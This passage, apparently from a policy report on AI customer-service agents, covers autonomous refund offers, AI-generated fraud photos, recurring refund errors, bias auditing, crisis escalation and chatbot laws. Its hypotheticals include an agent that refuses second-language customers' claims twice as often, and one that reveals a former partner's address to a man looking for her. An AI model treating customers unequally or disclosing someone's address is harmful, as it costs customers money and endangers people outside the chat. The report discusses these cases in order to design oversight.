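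The platform paid out more in refunds but spent less on processing, and customers with access to the AI offers bought more afterwards. The policy raised profits overall. Fang and colleagues also found signs that customers behaved strategically, which could mean some learned to seek refunds they didn't need. Their abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

A platform can pay out more in refunds and still save money. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 customers are unhappy with a $40 item and 60 of them return it. The platform pays $2,400 in refunds and $600 for handling, and recovers $300 by reselling the goods, for a total cost of $2,700. If it instead offers a $28 refund without requiring a return and 90 customers accept, it pays $2,520. That is $120 more in refunds but $180 less in total cost. Seven false claims at $28 each would be enough to cancel the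 saving.

False claims are also becoming easier to support. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* that online dispute resolution normally assumes that digital evidence truthfully reflects physical reality. A customer can now generate a photograph that shows an intact mug as cracked. The photograph may also fool an employee, so a human check on the agent's decision is only as reliable as the other evidence, such as the courier's records or the customer's past claims.

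Fang and colleagues describe the technology as autonomous, but the abstract doesn't establish whether people reviewed any offers before customers saw them. Since the experiment compared AI offers with an ordinary returns process, it also can't show what human review would have added. Profit is the wrong measure of whether individual customers got a fair deal, because a platform could profit from offering too little to people who rarely complain.

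The researchers may have had close ties to the platform. In a separate paper, *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) disclosed that Fang and Yuan had consulted for their partner platform and that Zhang had been its employee. This doesn't establish the same relationship in the refund study, but it is a reason to want an independent replication.

An offer is less dangerous than a refusal as long as the customer can turn it down and return the product for a full refund. But someone too ill to carry a parcel to the post office may accept $28 because they can't make the return needed to get the full $40. If the retailer knows this, it could offer to collect the parcel or let an employee approve the full amount without a return.

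### Five dollars, six thousand times

Nearly all of these rules apply to one decision or one type of system, so they can miss a small error that recurs. Suppose the retailer's agent omits the $5 delivery charge when it refunds cancelled orders. At 6,000 such refunds a month, customers lose $30,000 a month. Each refund is well below the $50 approval limit, and few people would call a missing $5 a significant effect on their lives. Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, doesn't include refunds, however many customers lose money.

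Transcript reviewers should catch this mistake quickly if they compare refunds with orders, but unequal treatment is much harder to find. Suppose the retailer receives 8,000 refund claims a month, including 1,000 from customers who write in a second language. The agent refuses 8% of those customers' claims and 4% of everyone else's, although the claims are equally sound. A random sample of 1,000 claims would include, on average, 10 refusals among 125 second-language customers and 35 among the other 875, a gap that could be chance. Across the full month, the agent would refuse 80 of 1,000 and 280 of 7,000, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

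Each refusal might look reasonable to the employee who checks it, and the problem appears only when someone compares groups of customers. Software can count refusals in every chat, but a person has to decide which comparisons to make and whether a difference has a legitimate cause. The retailer may also need to handle sensitive data to make these comparisons. The European Union now allows this in exceptional cases to detect bias, under strict conditions, including in systems that are not high-risk.

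The retailer should therefore set limits on totals as well as on single decisions. It might investigate whenever one rule leads to more than 100 refusals in a week or the average refund falls by 5% without a change in policy.

### A customer in crisis

A firm can sort conversations when they arrive, as Taobao did, but a chat that starts with low stakes may later become consequential.

A customer asks where her parcel is, and the agent says it will arrive on Thursday. She replies that it contains the supplies for her insulin pump and that she has enough for one more day. A two-day delay could now put her in hospital. Another customer asks for a refund and then writes that he has lost his job and doesn't want to be alive any more, so his safety is now more urgent than the refund.

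An agent can endanger someone who isn't in the chat by answering a request that looks as safe as any a retailer receives. For example, a man who knows his former partner's name and postcode asks where "our" order is going, and the agent reads out her new address. To prevent this, the agent could confirm an address that the customer supplies but never reveal one, or ask for a code that the retailer has sent to the account holder's phone.

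The software should reassess the risk after every message and keep the highest level it has found:

new risk level = the higher of the old level and the level of the latest message.

Only a person should be able to lower a conversation's risk level. Wu and colleagues reset the record of failed attempts when the topic changes, but the risk level should carry over. If a customer mentions suicide and then asks about his voucher, the software must not return him to the ordinary queue.

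A very sensitive detector is affordable here because such messages are rare and quick to read. Suppose five of the retailer's 100,000 monthly customers write something that suggests a danger to life. A detector that falsely flags 0.5% of the other chats would raise about 500 false alarms. An employee who spent a minute on each flagged message would need less than nine hours a month, at a cost of about $210. Choosing a stricter threshold to save that money would be hard to defend.

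The agent's first reply matters because even a fast handover takes time. In that reply, the agent can give the number for emergency services or a crisis line and tell the customer that a person is joining. The customer should then go to the front of the queue, although AB 1609 doesn't require companies to put urgent cases first.

The employee is not a counsellor, so she needs a short procedure, a colleague who can take her other chats, and permission to call the emergency services. The retailer may have a delivery address that would help responders find the customer. The GDPR allows a company to use personal data when this is necessary to protect someone's life, but an employee who doesn't know that may hesitate to share it for fear of breaking privacy rules.

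Laws on chatbots and suicide mostly concern products that people use for companionship. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. It excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service. A retailer that gives its agent a personality and encourages customers to come back for a chat might not qualify for that exclusion.

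China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services concern systems that simulate a personality and interact with people emotionally, so an ordinary support agent appears to fall outside them. In the December 2025 draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, proposed requiring a person to take over the conversation when a user explicitly threatens suicide or self-harm, and requiring the provider to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. A retailer will rarely know who that contact is, but it can have a person take over such conversations without waiting for a law to require it.
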